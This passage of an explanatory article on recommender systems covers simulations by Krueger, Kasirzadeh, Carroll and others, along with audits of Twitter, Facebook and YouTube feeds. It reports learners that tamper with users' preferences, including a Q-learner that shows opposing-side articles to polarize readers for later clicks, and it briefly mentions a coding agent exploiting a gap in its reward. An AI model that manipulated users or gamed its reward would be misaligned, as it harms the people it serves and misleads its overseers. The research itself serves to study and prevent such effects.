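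Krueger and colleagues separated this mechanism from the more obvious one, a longer time horizon. When they used REINFORCE as the outer loop and gave it the summed reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. They also tried Q-learning, which keeps an average reward for each move, without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, it settled into cooperating most of the time. Most defections in its record followed other defections and most cooperation followed cooperation, so the average reward for defecting wasn't clearly higher. This happened only when they gave the learner an artificial first memory and a fixed starting position. Otherwise, it always defected. The result shows that a learner that isn't rewarded for future outcomes can still behave as if it were, but not that this is common.

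Scoring each version only on the last day of an A/B test does not keep long-run influence out of a company's decisions. By then, each version has been influencing its users since the first day, and its score reflects that.

### Context swapping

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that each one moves on before it can benefit from its own influence. In the dilemma test, a learner that cooperates leaves a better position for the next learner, which is its rival because selection compares the learners with one another.

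Context swapping brought steering close to its level under ordinary training in both unit tests and eliminated the failures in Q-learning. The exception was small populations with very short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then built a toy news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, the simulation draws a reader, with more loyal types more likely to appear. The recommender, a small neural network trained to predict clicks, chooses the top article. The reader's type then becomes more loyal in proportion to its interest in that article. Its interest in that type of article also rises, at the expense of its other interests. So the recommender can change both who reads the site and what they like.

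One experiment consisted of 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without population-based training, which selected for accuracy every ten steps. Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the readership and its interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the readership had typically narrowed to a single type of reader.

On this toy site, a better recommender will change readers more even if nothing selects for changing them, because it shows people their favourite topic more often. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Those under population-based training caused more change than those without it when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. They conclude that only fairly strong predictors can pick up the incentive to change readers. That is plausible, but accuracy is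 an awkward basis for the comparison because readers with narrower interests are easier to predict. The 60% figure is also specific to the toy site and can't be used as a threshold for real ones.

The experiment shows that selection can increase how much simulated readers change without anyone altering the score. This happened only when the reader types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests. The simulated readers change by design, so the experiment can't show that real readers do.

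Context swapping didn't work on the news site. It had no significant effect on how fast or how far readers changed under population-based training, and it hampered learning when population-based training wasn't used. The copies of the site become less alike as their readers change, so a recommender that moves between them has to serve a different audience each time.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran a version of the same site with 100 random seeds in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* and got a slightly different result. Context swapping slowed the change in preferences at first, because it slowed learning, but later it produced more change than not swapping. Training on varied audiences eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and accurate recommenders show people the same topic more often.

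Farquhar and colleagues propose changing how the outer loop scores a recommender. The new score is how well the recommender would have done if its recommendations had not altered anyone's preferences. The simplest of their three methods uses the readers' original preferences to calculate the score. Another simulates how preferences would have developed under random recommendations, and the third assumes that each reader type's favourite topic grows slightly more popular by itself. All three reduced the change in preferences without meaningful harm to accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Loyalty still changed as before, which they intended because they see nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good service.

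Preferences still drifted under all three methods. They drifted somewhat even under random recommendations, because these readers grow fonder of whatever they see. Removing an incentive to change people therefore doesn't prevent changes that come as a side effect. The corrected score is also hard to compute in practice, because it depends on what readers would have wanted if the recommender had acted differently. Experiments alone can't show that for effects beyond a single step. A simulation can, but a company would have to trust its model of its users.

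### How companies test and launch

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. It reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. Booking.com runs over 25,000, Microsoft about 100,000 and Meta hundreds of thousands. A typical test lasts between three days and three months.

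Those totals cover buttons, prices, emails and much else, so they don't amount to 100,000 rounds of selection on one trait. But in the flattery example, twenty rounds on one component are enough to matter, and a team that finished one round a week would complete them in five months.

*Towards Continuous Compounding Effects and Agile Practices in Educational Experimentation* (2021) reports that 70% of promising ideas don't improve their target metric, rising to 80–90% for systems that are already well optimized. This high failure rate slows the search, since a round without a winner leaves the old version in place, but it also makes the process selective.

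Many companies have a written rule for choosing the winning version. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes the simplest one: launch the version with the largest effect on the main business metric, such as revenue or long-term retention. It then proposes comparing rules by the total gain each would have produced across a company's past experiments. A company that does this is optimizing its selection rule as well as its product. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) describes a more cautious rule, under which a change ships only if at least one success metric improves significantly and no guardrail metric (a measure the company wants to protect) worsens by more than a set margin.

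Guardrails protect only what they measure, so the flattering wordings would pass unless somebody had thought to measure flattery. The losses a guardrail allows can also add up. If every launch may lower user satisfaction by 0.5% relative to the version before it, twenty launches could lower it by almost 10% without any of them breaking the rule.

People can step in where a rule falls short. Sigerson and colleagues report that launch decisions weigh test results alongside judgments about costs and benefits that the metrics leave out. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* describes a thorough version of this process. In 2023, the company ran 16,871 live experiments on Search, usually starting with 0.1% of users, and launched 4,781 changes. Engineers and data scientists reviewed the evidence for each proposed change, including evidence from outside raters, who carried out 719,326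 quality tests and compared results with and without a change in 124,942 more. These raters are a useful check on steering, because a change that gets users into the habit of clicking more will raise the live metrics but won't make the results look better to a rater who hasn't picked up the habit.

Human review is weaker when reviewers see only the metrics that the search has already raised. Reviewers can also set doubts aside when the numbers look good, as OpenAI's reviewers did before the April 2025 ChatGPT update.

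### What a short test rewards

Population-based training in the simulations could run for thousands of steps with the same simulated readers. An A/B test usually ends within weeks, so a change in users influences the choice of version only if it affects the metric by then. If Maria's tastes narrow over a year, a two-week test of any single version will hardly show it, but a habit of opening the app at lunchtime could form before the test ends. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, a ranking change takes around a month to have half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. Short tests can also oversample the most active users, which gives their responses more weight in the choice of versions.

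The experts at the workshop mostly agreed that effects rarely change direction after a test ends. At Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. Sigerson and colleagues admit that such evidence is still scarce, and companies tend to stop unpromising tests early.

The known exceptions often involve the quality of content. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. The terms against clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts had the biggest effect. After a month, users in this group were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it recovered by three months and then rose above the comparison group's. A company that decided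 by the early results would have kept the clickbait and trashy videos, making its product worse even by its own long-run measure.

Short and long tests usually agree, which is useful to companies but is weak evidence against steering, because both tests count activity. A version that made people check the app compulsively would raise activity at both two weeks and two months, and so would a version that gave them better advice. One participant at the workshop described a related problem. If users who are active after seven days also tend to be active after 60, a team that starts sending notifications every seven days can raise the early number so that it no longer predicts the later one.

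### Versions that share their data

Unlike the learners in the simulations, which each had their own copy of the world, the versions in an A/B test share one world and often share training data. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting distortion symbiosis bias and confirms it in a large test on a global recommender system. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) explains the mechanism with an example. If one version gets its users to engage with newer content, their clicks become training data for both versions.

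This partly resembles accidental context swapping, because when one version produces convenient data, its competitor benefits too. But A/B tests usually keep each person in the same group throughout, so a change in Maria's habits still counts toward the results of the version that caused it. Changes in things the groups share, such as the training data or how crowded the restaurants are, affect both versions' results. Company tests should therefore select more strongly for changes in individual users than for changes in the world around them.

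Separating the training data would make the comparison fairer, although Brennan and colleagues note that it leaves each version with less data to learn from. It would also give each version the full benefit of any data it had made easier to predict. A company that separates the data for good statistical reasons may therefore reveal an incentive to make data more predictable, which sharing the data had partly hidden.

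### More variants, and fewer people in the loop

Large platforms can detect very small effects in A/B tests, so noise protects them less than one might expect. Wang and colleagues list nine changes that YouTube's software agents discovered, and six of them each produced a statistically significant gain of between 0.03% and 0.08% in a YouTube-wide metric. Tests this sensitive can select for a very small benefit, including one that comes from changing viewers. We can't tell from the reported figures whether any of the gains came about this way.

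Selection also depends on how varied the agents' ideas are. Without specific instructions, the agents proposed small changes, such as a learning rate of 0.11 after one of 0.1. The developers had to instruct them to balance exploration, exploitation and innovation, which widened the range of variants to select from.

*RecHarness* (2026) argues that this kind of open-ended search is inefficient because each trial takes substantial resources, gives noisy results, and rarely succeeds. But enough attempts can make up for a low success rate. At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, the system in *AgentX* (2026) turned 374 ideas into ten launchable changes in three weeks, a success rate of under 3%. Users' time in the app rose by 0.561%. Poor results on guardrail metrics can block a change there, and people review proposals before deployment.

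A smaller job done by the YouTube agents may be the closest real counterpart to the outer loop in the unit tests. The agents adjusted four numbers in the recommender's reward formula. They had no offline measure to guide them, so they tried settings on live traffic and compared the business metrics. In two weeks they found a setting that improved both the metric for YouTube as a whole and the one for the page in question, which engineers had spent several months looking for.

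## Learning over many steps, and the gain from changing the user

An A/B test can favour a version that has changed its users even though no part of the software calculated that the change would improve the results. Some training methods do make that calculation. They credit each suggestion with what the user does later as well as the immediate response, so an effect on the user's tastes counts during training itself.

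### Recommendation as a sequence of decisions

Researchers usually describe this kind of learning with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices in which each choice affects the next situation. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) matches its parts to a recommender. The *state* is the user and their history with the system, the *action* is the item shown, the *reward* is the user's feedback, and the *transition* is the item's effect on the state. In practice the reward is usually an engagement metric. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, so that a reward *k* steps away counts γ<sup>*k*</sup> times as much as a reward now. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing an item in each state, with the highest expected total discounted reward.

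The software has only part of the state, because it logs users' clicks and not their interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice follows politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. Their logs are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. An accurate model therefore needs a hidden variable for each user's interests, which recommendations may change. A learning algorithm can benefit from such a change without representing it, as long as some recommendations tend to precede more clicks than others.

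Suppose Maria's restaurant app makes one suggestion on each of two Fridays and earns a reward of 1 for each booking. If it suggests a noodle bar that suits her, there is a 50% chance she books this Friday. That suggestion doesn't change her tastes, so the chance is also 50% next Friday. If it suggests a burger chain, the chance is only 40% this Friday, but the suggestion nudges her towards chain food and the chance rises to 70% next Friday. The expected total reward for each option is the first Friday's chance plus γ times the second's.

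| Shown this Friday | Chance now | Chance next Friday | Total, γ = 0 | Total, γ = 0.5 | Total, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noodle bar | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Burger chain | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1.03 |

A learner shows the noodle bar if γ is below 0.5 and the chain, which is the worse suggestion for tonight, if γ is above 0.5. Q-learning, for instance, keeps a running estimate of the total reward that follows each action in each state. Once the app has tried both suggestions on enough people like Maria, the estimates settle near 0.95 for the noodle bar and 1.03 for the chain, so the app shows the chain without any record of why it did better.

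### Russell's claim and its premises

The best-known claim about this incentive comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) told senators that social media recommenders raise engagement by gradually changing users so that their choices become more predictable, rather than by learning what suits them. He repeated the point in a later statement to the Senate, describing people turned into "more predictable consumers of content". He added in his testimony that users with extreme views are probably more predictable, so polarization would follow even though the algorithms are politically neutral.

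For this to happen on a real platform, several things have to be true together:

- Recommendations change what people want, and not only what they know about.
- Some of those changes produce more engagement.
- The score includes the later engagement, either because training looks far enough ahead or because the company selects versions on it.
- The learner can detect the gain among all the other things that affect engagement.
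- For the political conclusion, people with extreme views are more profitable to serve than moderates.

A click-maximizing system gains when a user becomes more likely to click on the best item it can offer. If a reader clicks on half of all politics articles and half of all sports articles, the system can expect a click rate of at most 50%. A reader who clicks on 80% of politics articles and 20% of sports articles has the same average interest, but the system can get 80% by showing only politics. Concentrated tastes therefore raise the click rate, provided the platform has enough of the right content. Predictability alone doesn't produce clicks, since someone who never opens the app is perfectly predictable. It matters for its own sake only when the system is scored on predictive accuracy, as on the toy news site of Krueger and colleagues.

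Detecting such an effect is harder than the example of the two Fridays suggests. Suppose a suggestion raises the chance of a booking a week later from 50% to 51%. To distinguish that from luck, a learner needs roughly 20,000 users who saw the suggestion and 20,000 who didn't. Large platforms have many times that number, but the learner has to find the effect separately for many kinds of user and item. Better matching to existing tastes also usually offers larger gains sooner.

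In his testimony, Russell writes that "theoretical analysis and simulations suggest" the conclusion, and he cites one paper, which he co-wrote. According to that paper, nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Russell blames the companies' secrecy, which prevents outsiders from running large-scale experiments. That is a good reason to give researchers access, but the evidence he offers still falls well short of supporting the claim about systems in use.

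### User tampering in a simulated news feed

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a learner would find a gain from changing users if one existed. They use the term "user tampering" for a recommender manipulating a user's opinions to raise long-term engagement. Tampering is *learnable* if recommendations can change the user's hidden interests in a way that raises expected reward. A recommender *exploits* it if, in at least one state, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This definition applies the test for agent-like behaviour to one effect, the change in the user's preferences.

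Their simulated feed shows each user 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user begins with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two sources. The "moderate left" user begins with a 30% chance for left-wing articles, 25% for centrist ones and 10% for right-wing ones. Two right-wing users mirror these, and the fifth user is a centrist. Whenever a partisan user sees an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's articles goes up, to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research that found exposure to opposing views can increase polarization.

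Under the rule, provoking a user can sacrifice clicks now to gain more later. Showing the strong left user a right-wing article loses 0.3 of a click (0.4 − 0.1). With 20 articles still to come, this increases total clicks if it raises the later click rate by more than 0.3 ÷ 20, or 1.5 percentage points. With two articles to come, it would have to raise the rate by more than 15 points. A recommender that provokes a user should therefore do it early, but only after finding out which side they are on.

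The trained policy did this. It used Q-learning, and its only input was how many articles from each source the user had seen and clicked. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their leaning. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing articles, despite their low click rate, and in the second half it switched to left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist, whom the rule doesn't polarize, got ordinary centrist articles. The same three phases appeared with simulated users not used in training.

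Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that shows random articles for the first third of the session, then sticks with whichever source has done best. It earned a similar total reward. This concerns them because training kept producing the tampering policy even though a less manipulative one earned almost as much. It also means that deliberate tampering added little reward in this environment, so a developer who recognized it could remove it without losing much. The comparison is imperfect because about three of the first ten random articles come from the opposing side and polarize the user by accident.

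The learner found a route that the simulation contained by design, and Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that the set-up is highly abstract. They used a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges to the best policy. Large platforms would need the deep-learning version, which lacks that guarantee, so a real recommender might never find the same route.

### Forecasting preference shifts before release

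Before releasing a new recommender, a company would ideally learn how it would change people. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind Russell's footnote, proposes a method for predicting this and tests it on simulated users.

In the simulation, a user's taste is a direction on a circle, and users engage more with items that point closer to that direction. At each step, the user chooses from a list, with some randomness. Their taste then moves towards one that would be convenient given the lists they have come to expect, although loyalty to their current taste limits the shift. Users with tastes in some parts of the circle choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Carroll and colleagues write that they picked a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on its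 incentive to change preferences, and that not every real setting will be like this.

Carroll and colleagues scored each recommender's results in three ways. Ordinary engagement measures how well the items a user chose match the user's taste at the time. The other two scores measure how well the same items match the taste the user started with, and the taste the user would have developed if the lists had been random. Carroll and colleagues call the change in taste under random lists a "natural" shift, and treat both the initial taste and the naturally shifted one as "safe". The penalized recommenders trained on the sum of all three scores, so they lost reward when users chose items that matched the safe tastes poorly.

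| Items valued by | Short horizon | Long horizon | Short horizon, penalized | Long horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Taste at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Taste after random lists | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one. But judged by their original tastes, users got no value from what they were now choosing, because the recommender had driven most of them into one small region of the circle. The short-horizon recommender pushed users the same way, though less strongly. The penalty largely prevented the shift. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement with the penalty was 5.28, which is 30% below the unpenalized long-horizon result. That is a large loss for a company that ships changes worth a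 fraction of a percent. Compared with the short-horizon recommender, the loss is only about 8%.

These figures come from recommenders that trained directly on the simulated users. A real company can't observe tastes and wouldn't want to train an untested recommender on its customers, so Carroll and colleagues also built a learned user model. This is a neural network trained on logs of what past recommenders showed and what people chose. It estimates the user's current taste, and an assumed rule turns that taste into a predicted choice. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the logged ones.

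To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the company takes a user's history and has the new recommender produce the next list. The user model predicts which item the user would choose, and the software adds the list and the choice to the history and repeats the process. After many runs, the company can estimate how users' tastes would change without showing any real person a list from the new system.

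With 7,500 short histories for training, the model estimated tastes nearly as well as a calculation that had access to the simulation's true rules. It also forecast the shift under random lists, even though none of its training data came from them. It was much less accurate about the systems that most needed checking. For a long-horizon recommender that Carroll and colleagues trained inside the learned model without a penalty, it estimated a combined score of 7.17, while the true score was 3.36. For the penalized version, the estimate was 15.15 and the true score 15.52. The model still ranked the two correctly, but anyone who used its scores to pass or fail a system would have underestimated the harm from the unpenalized recommender.

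The method also depends on the assumed rule for how people choose. When that rule was wrong, the model predicted choices less accurately, which a company could notice in its own data. Real tastes are harder to model because they depend on beliefs, moods and events that are left out when tastes are represented on a circle.

### Which deployed recommenders look ahead

Reinforcement learning doesn't automatically reward changes in users. The simple version of Cursor's Tab reward, for instance, covers only the programmer's response to a single suggestion.

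Carroll and colleagues report significant gains in real-world performance from reinforcement learning for recommenders, and name YouTube and Meta among the companies leading this work. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite Horizon, an applied reinforcement learning platform that Facebook described in 2018. Facebook has used it to decide which notifications to send, with a form of Q-learning that can take later responses into account. Notifications are an obvious place to look for induced habits, but it isn't clear whether a short-horizon method would have done as well there.

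According to the talk abstract *User Manipulation in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, 2023), many recommenders had switched by 2023 to optimizing long-term engagement, using methods such as reinforcement learning. The abstract treats it as an open question whether real systems would act on the incentives this creates.

Practice in 2025 and 2026 is harder to establish. YouTube's recommender has a reward formula, which the company's software agents now help to write, but the formula doesn't show how far ahead training counts rewards. This horizon matters more than whether the method is called "reinforcement learning". Even with a short horizon, the system could still be optimized for long-run results, because companies choose between versions partly on long-run retention.

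### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to train only on immediate responses. In the example with Maria, setting γ to zero makes the noodle bar score highest. But the system then also ignores good long-term effects, such as a user's growing trust after honest suggestions. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the short-horizon recommender got 24% less engagement than the long-horizon one, and it still changed people's tastes.

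Dean and Morgenstern show that a recommender can change a user's tastes a lot without planning ahead. In their model, a user's liking for an item runs from −1 to 1. Each time the user sees an item they like, their taste shifts towards it in proportion to how much they like it, and items they dislike push their taste away. Suppose a recommender keeps showing someone one item they barely like, at 0.2, and each showing strengthens the matching part of their taste by 10% relative to the rest. They like the item at 0.81 after 20 showings and at 0.99 after 40. Almost any policy in this model ends up with satisfied users, so high ratings are weak evidence of whether the system found what people wanted or people came to want what it showed them.

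They therefore study a different objective, keeping users' tastes where they began. If the available content is varied enough, the recommender can mix items so that their effects on taste roughly cancel out. But it has to know the user's initial taste, and each recommendation it makes to learn that taste also changes it a little.

Path-specific objectives, which Farquhar and colleagues tried on the toy news site, allow a longer horizon but do not reward the system for changing people. The developers first mark part of the world as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Farquhar and colleagues give political beliefs as an example. Training then scores each action as if the delicate part had developed in some default way.

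In one of the paper's examples, an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching an ice cream by a long path and 10 for reaching it by a short path, which a person is blocking. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10. The path-specific agent scores the short path as if the person were still in the way, so it takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. It responds to changes in the delicate part of the world but has no incentive to cause them.

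For Maria, the method would value next Friday by the taste she would have had anyway. The chain's total at γ = 0.9 falls from 1.03 to 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.85, below the noodle bar's 0.95. The company loses the engagement it was gaining from changed tastes. As on the news site, the objective does nothing to prevent side effects. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the method is safe only where the delicate part is stable, meaning that undirected influence is unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political preferences might qualify, since they already withstand pressure from many directions, but they also note that the assumption would fail if the content a user finds most interesting happened to be the content that radicalizes them. A recommender could then radicalize people just by serving their current interests.

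The penalty used by Carroll and colleagues does cover side effects, because it applies whenever users choose things their safe selves wouldn't have valued, whatever the cause. But it also rewards the system for keeping people near the baseline. A recommender that scores higher when Maria's tastes don't change may stop showing her anything that could broaden them. Like path-specific scoring, the penalty requires a user model the company can trust.

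Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest having several components share the decision. Those representing other interests, such as creators or society at large, could learn over long horizons, while the component representing the user would not. They offer this as a research direction and haven't tested it.

### Advice that is meant to change people

All advice changes preferences to some extent, and people often seek it for that reason. Suppose the burger chain in Maria's example were an Ethiopian restaurant. She is unsure about it, so the chance of a booking is 40%. The suggestion makes her curious, she comes to love the food, and the following Friday the chance is 70%. The numbers and the app's choice at γ = 0.9 are the same as before, but most people would call this excellent advice. A path-specific objective that treats her tastes as delicate would choose the noodle bar in both cases.

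If Maria had always liked those flavours and simply didn't know it, the meal informed her without changing her tastes. A designer could decide to reward the system for informing users and not for changing their tastes, but couldn't tell from bookings alone which had happened.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) treats this as an unsolved problem for any machine meant to serve human preferences. Newborns don't have the preferences of adults, so a rule against all preference change would be absurd. Yet it is hard to explain how someone could rationally choose to change their preferences, since their future self would be less likely to do what they now want. A machine that helps someone over many years also has to serve their present preferences, their future ones or some average of the two. Russell notes that culture and propaganda already shape people's preferences to suit those in power,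 so existing influences don't provide a neutral baseline.

The baselines in these papers are all rough. Using a person's initial taste as the baseline makes every later change suspect. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe someone who becomes interested in politics on their own but keeps getting a feed based on their old interests. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users with people who could see all available content and had full control over how their tastes developed. Since no such people exist, they use random lists, which at least remove the recommender's choices. But a random list still reflects whatever creators have produced, and in their simulation random lists also moved tastes, away from where the recommenders pushed them. By their own account, their list of safe shifts is incomplete, so a recommender that departs from it needs investigation but isn't necessarily harmful.

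Asking only whether the system earned credit for the change removes some of the difficulty. This test doesn't require anyone to rank tastes, and it fits the definition of steering better than a measure of how far people moved. It still needs a baseline, because the credit depends on what would have happened otherwise, and it rules out some changes that people would welcome. One way to allow those changes is to make an exception when users request them. If Maria asks the app to help her learn to like spicy food, a change in her taste is the service she wanted, and the company can openly reward the system for it.

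## What engagement-ranked feeds select and whether they change people

The simulated users in these experiments changed because their designers had made them changeable. Researchers looking for similar changes in real people have studied social media feeds most closely. An engagement-ranked feed predicts how likely a user is to react to each post in various ways, combines the predictions into a score and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. Twitter's formula in April 2023 combined ten such predictions, including how likely the user was to retweet a tweet, reply to it or stay on it for at least two minutes.

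A ranking like this can fail as advice by filling a feed with posts that people would rather not see. It steers people only if the posts also change readers, or the people who write the posts, in a way that raises the score.

### What Twitter's ranking promoted

The most careful audit of a feed's contents is *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025). In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom the user chose to follow.

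The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations of the ratings in the chronological feed. The "other side" is the reader's political out-group.

| Outcome | Effect of the ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets | +0.37 |
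| Partisanship of the tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Readers can misjudge a tweet's tone, so Milli and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets, with similar results. They had predicted that the ranked feed would leave people happier and less angry, because platforms use A/B tests to keep the versions that bring users back. Readers did feel slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

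X (Twitter until July 2023) still showed this pattern in later audits. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports 39.2% more toxic posts and 32.3% more polarizing posts in the ranked "For You" feed than in the chronological "Following" feed. The increase in toxic posts was 80.3% for left-leaning users and not significant for right-leaning users.

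Brady and colleagues built their own engagement ranking on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders supply feeds, and tested it on 2,000 Americans for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that, after the election, people with this feed saw 57.3% more political posts than people with a chronological one. The researchers had no commercial or political reason to promote such posts, so ranking by engagement seems to be enough to increase them, without anything specific to X.

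YouTube is a partial exception. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024) compared bots that copied real users' viewing with bots that started from the same histories and then followed the recommendations by a fixed rule. On average, the bots following recommendations watched less partisan content. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues argue in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) that public debate overstates how much problematic content the average person sees and how much algorithms are responsible for it. This is compatible with the Twitter audit, because a ranking can raise the share of hostile posts while most posts people see remain harmless.

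### Habit and considered preference

Twitter's own A/B tests found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. But when Milli and colleagues asked users about tweets from both feeds, they liked the ranked feed's tweets only slightly better overall and liked its political tweets less. A company that infers preference from time spent could therefore overestimate how much users prefer the ranked feed.

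One explanation is that people often linger on a post or reply to it on impulse, whereas a survey question gives them a moment to consider whether they want more like it. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined which kind of engagement was responsible. They asked 715 American X users about their personal values, such as tolerance and hedonism, using a standard scale of 19 values, and compared the answers with the values expressed in each person's two feeds. Posts from followed accounts matched people's stated values, while posts the algorithm amplified tended to conflict with them.

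Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that people agreed with, while replies often went to posts that offended them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but the algorithm appeared to give them disproportionate weight. The mismatch was greater for Democrats, and Epstein told the site that more research was needed to explain why. The pattern is consistent with a loop in which outrage leads to more outrage, but the study was observational and did not follow that loop over time.

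A feed can raise its engagement score by showing infuriating posts to a user who has always argued with them, without changing the user. The ranking exploits an existing reaction, much as Cursor's coding agent exploited a gap in its reward by asking questions. Such a ranking is bad advice that scores well, and a company could produce it by training on one response at a time.

Ranking by stated preferences also has problems. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what the person had said they wanted, and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, and so did its effect on how readers felt about the two groups. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility,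 the feed became much less hostile and no more one-sided. But the pool was only about twenty tweets, half of which came from the engagement ranking. A platform could search for civil posts from the other side that these users never had a chance to rate.

Users also disagree about which feed they want. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a poll in which 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, the figures were 38% and 44%. Heavy users click more, so an engagement metric gives extra weight to the people most likely to prefer algorithmic feeds.

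### When a company changes the metric

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning exchanges between people, especially friends and family, over passive viewing. It presented the change as good for users' well-being. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal used internal documents to describe how the interactions were scored. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or plain reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty, with adjustments for how close the people involved were.

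Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a photo of a friend's new kitchen and a 1% chance of writing a substantial comment on it. For a post attacking the user's political party, the chances are 2% and 5%. Leaving out the other signals, the scores are:

- Kitchen: 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.40
- Attack: 0.02 × 1 + 0.05 × 30 = 1.52

If a comment counted the same as a like, the kitchen would score higher, 0.11 to 0.07. The user is the same in both calculations, and only the weights differ.

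The publishers did change, according to the documents. European political parties told Facebook that the new ranking rewarded attacks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had moved its posts from 50% to 80% negative. The estimate had no comparison group, and a party has reasons to blame someone else for its tone. But Facebook's researchers took the complaints seriously enough to warn colleagues about the effect. In 2020, the company reduced part of the weighting for political and health posts. According to an internal note from that year, it wouldn't extend the fix to other subjects if that materially lowered the interaction metric.

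X has since reported a similar problem with replies. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, told critics of the feed in August 2026 that the component predicting replies had been the largest source of "ragebait", posts written to provoke anger, so the company had multiplied that component's weight by 15 for posts by friends. 404 Media reports that Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but he gave no data. If the figure is roughly right, much of what observers attribute to "the algorithm" depends on a few weights that people at the company can change quickly.

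Writers can learn from such weights without knowing what they are. *Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of millions of posts by members of the US Congress, in which partisan attacks drew far more engagement than posts about legislative achievements. This shows an incentive to attack, but not how many members responded to it or how much of the difference came from ranking rather than from readers who enjoy such attacks.

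### Switching the ranking off and on

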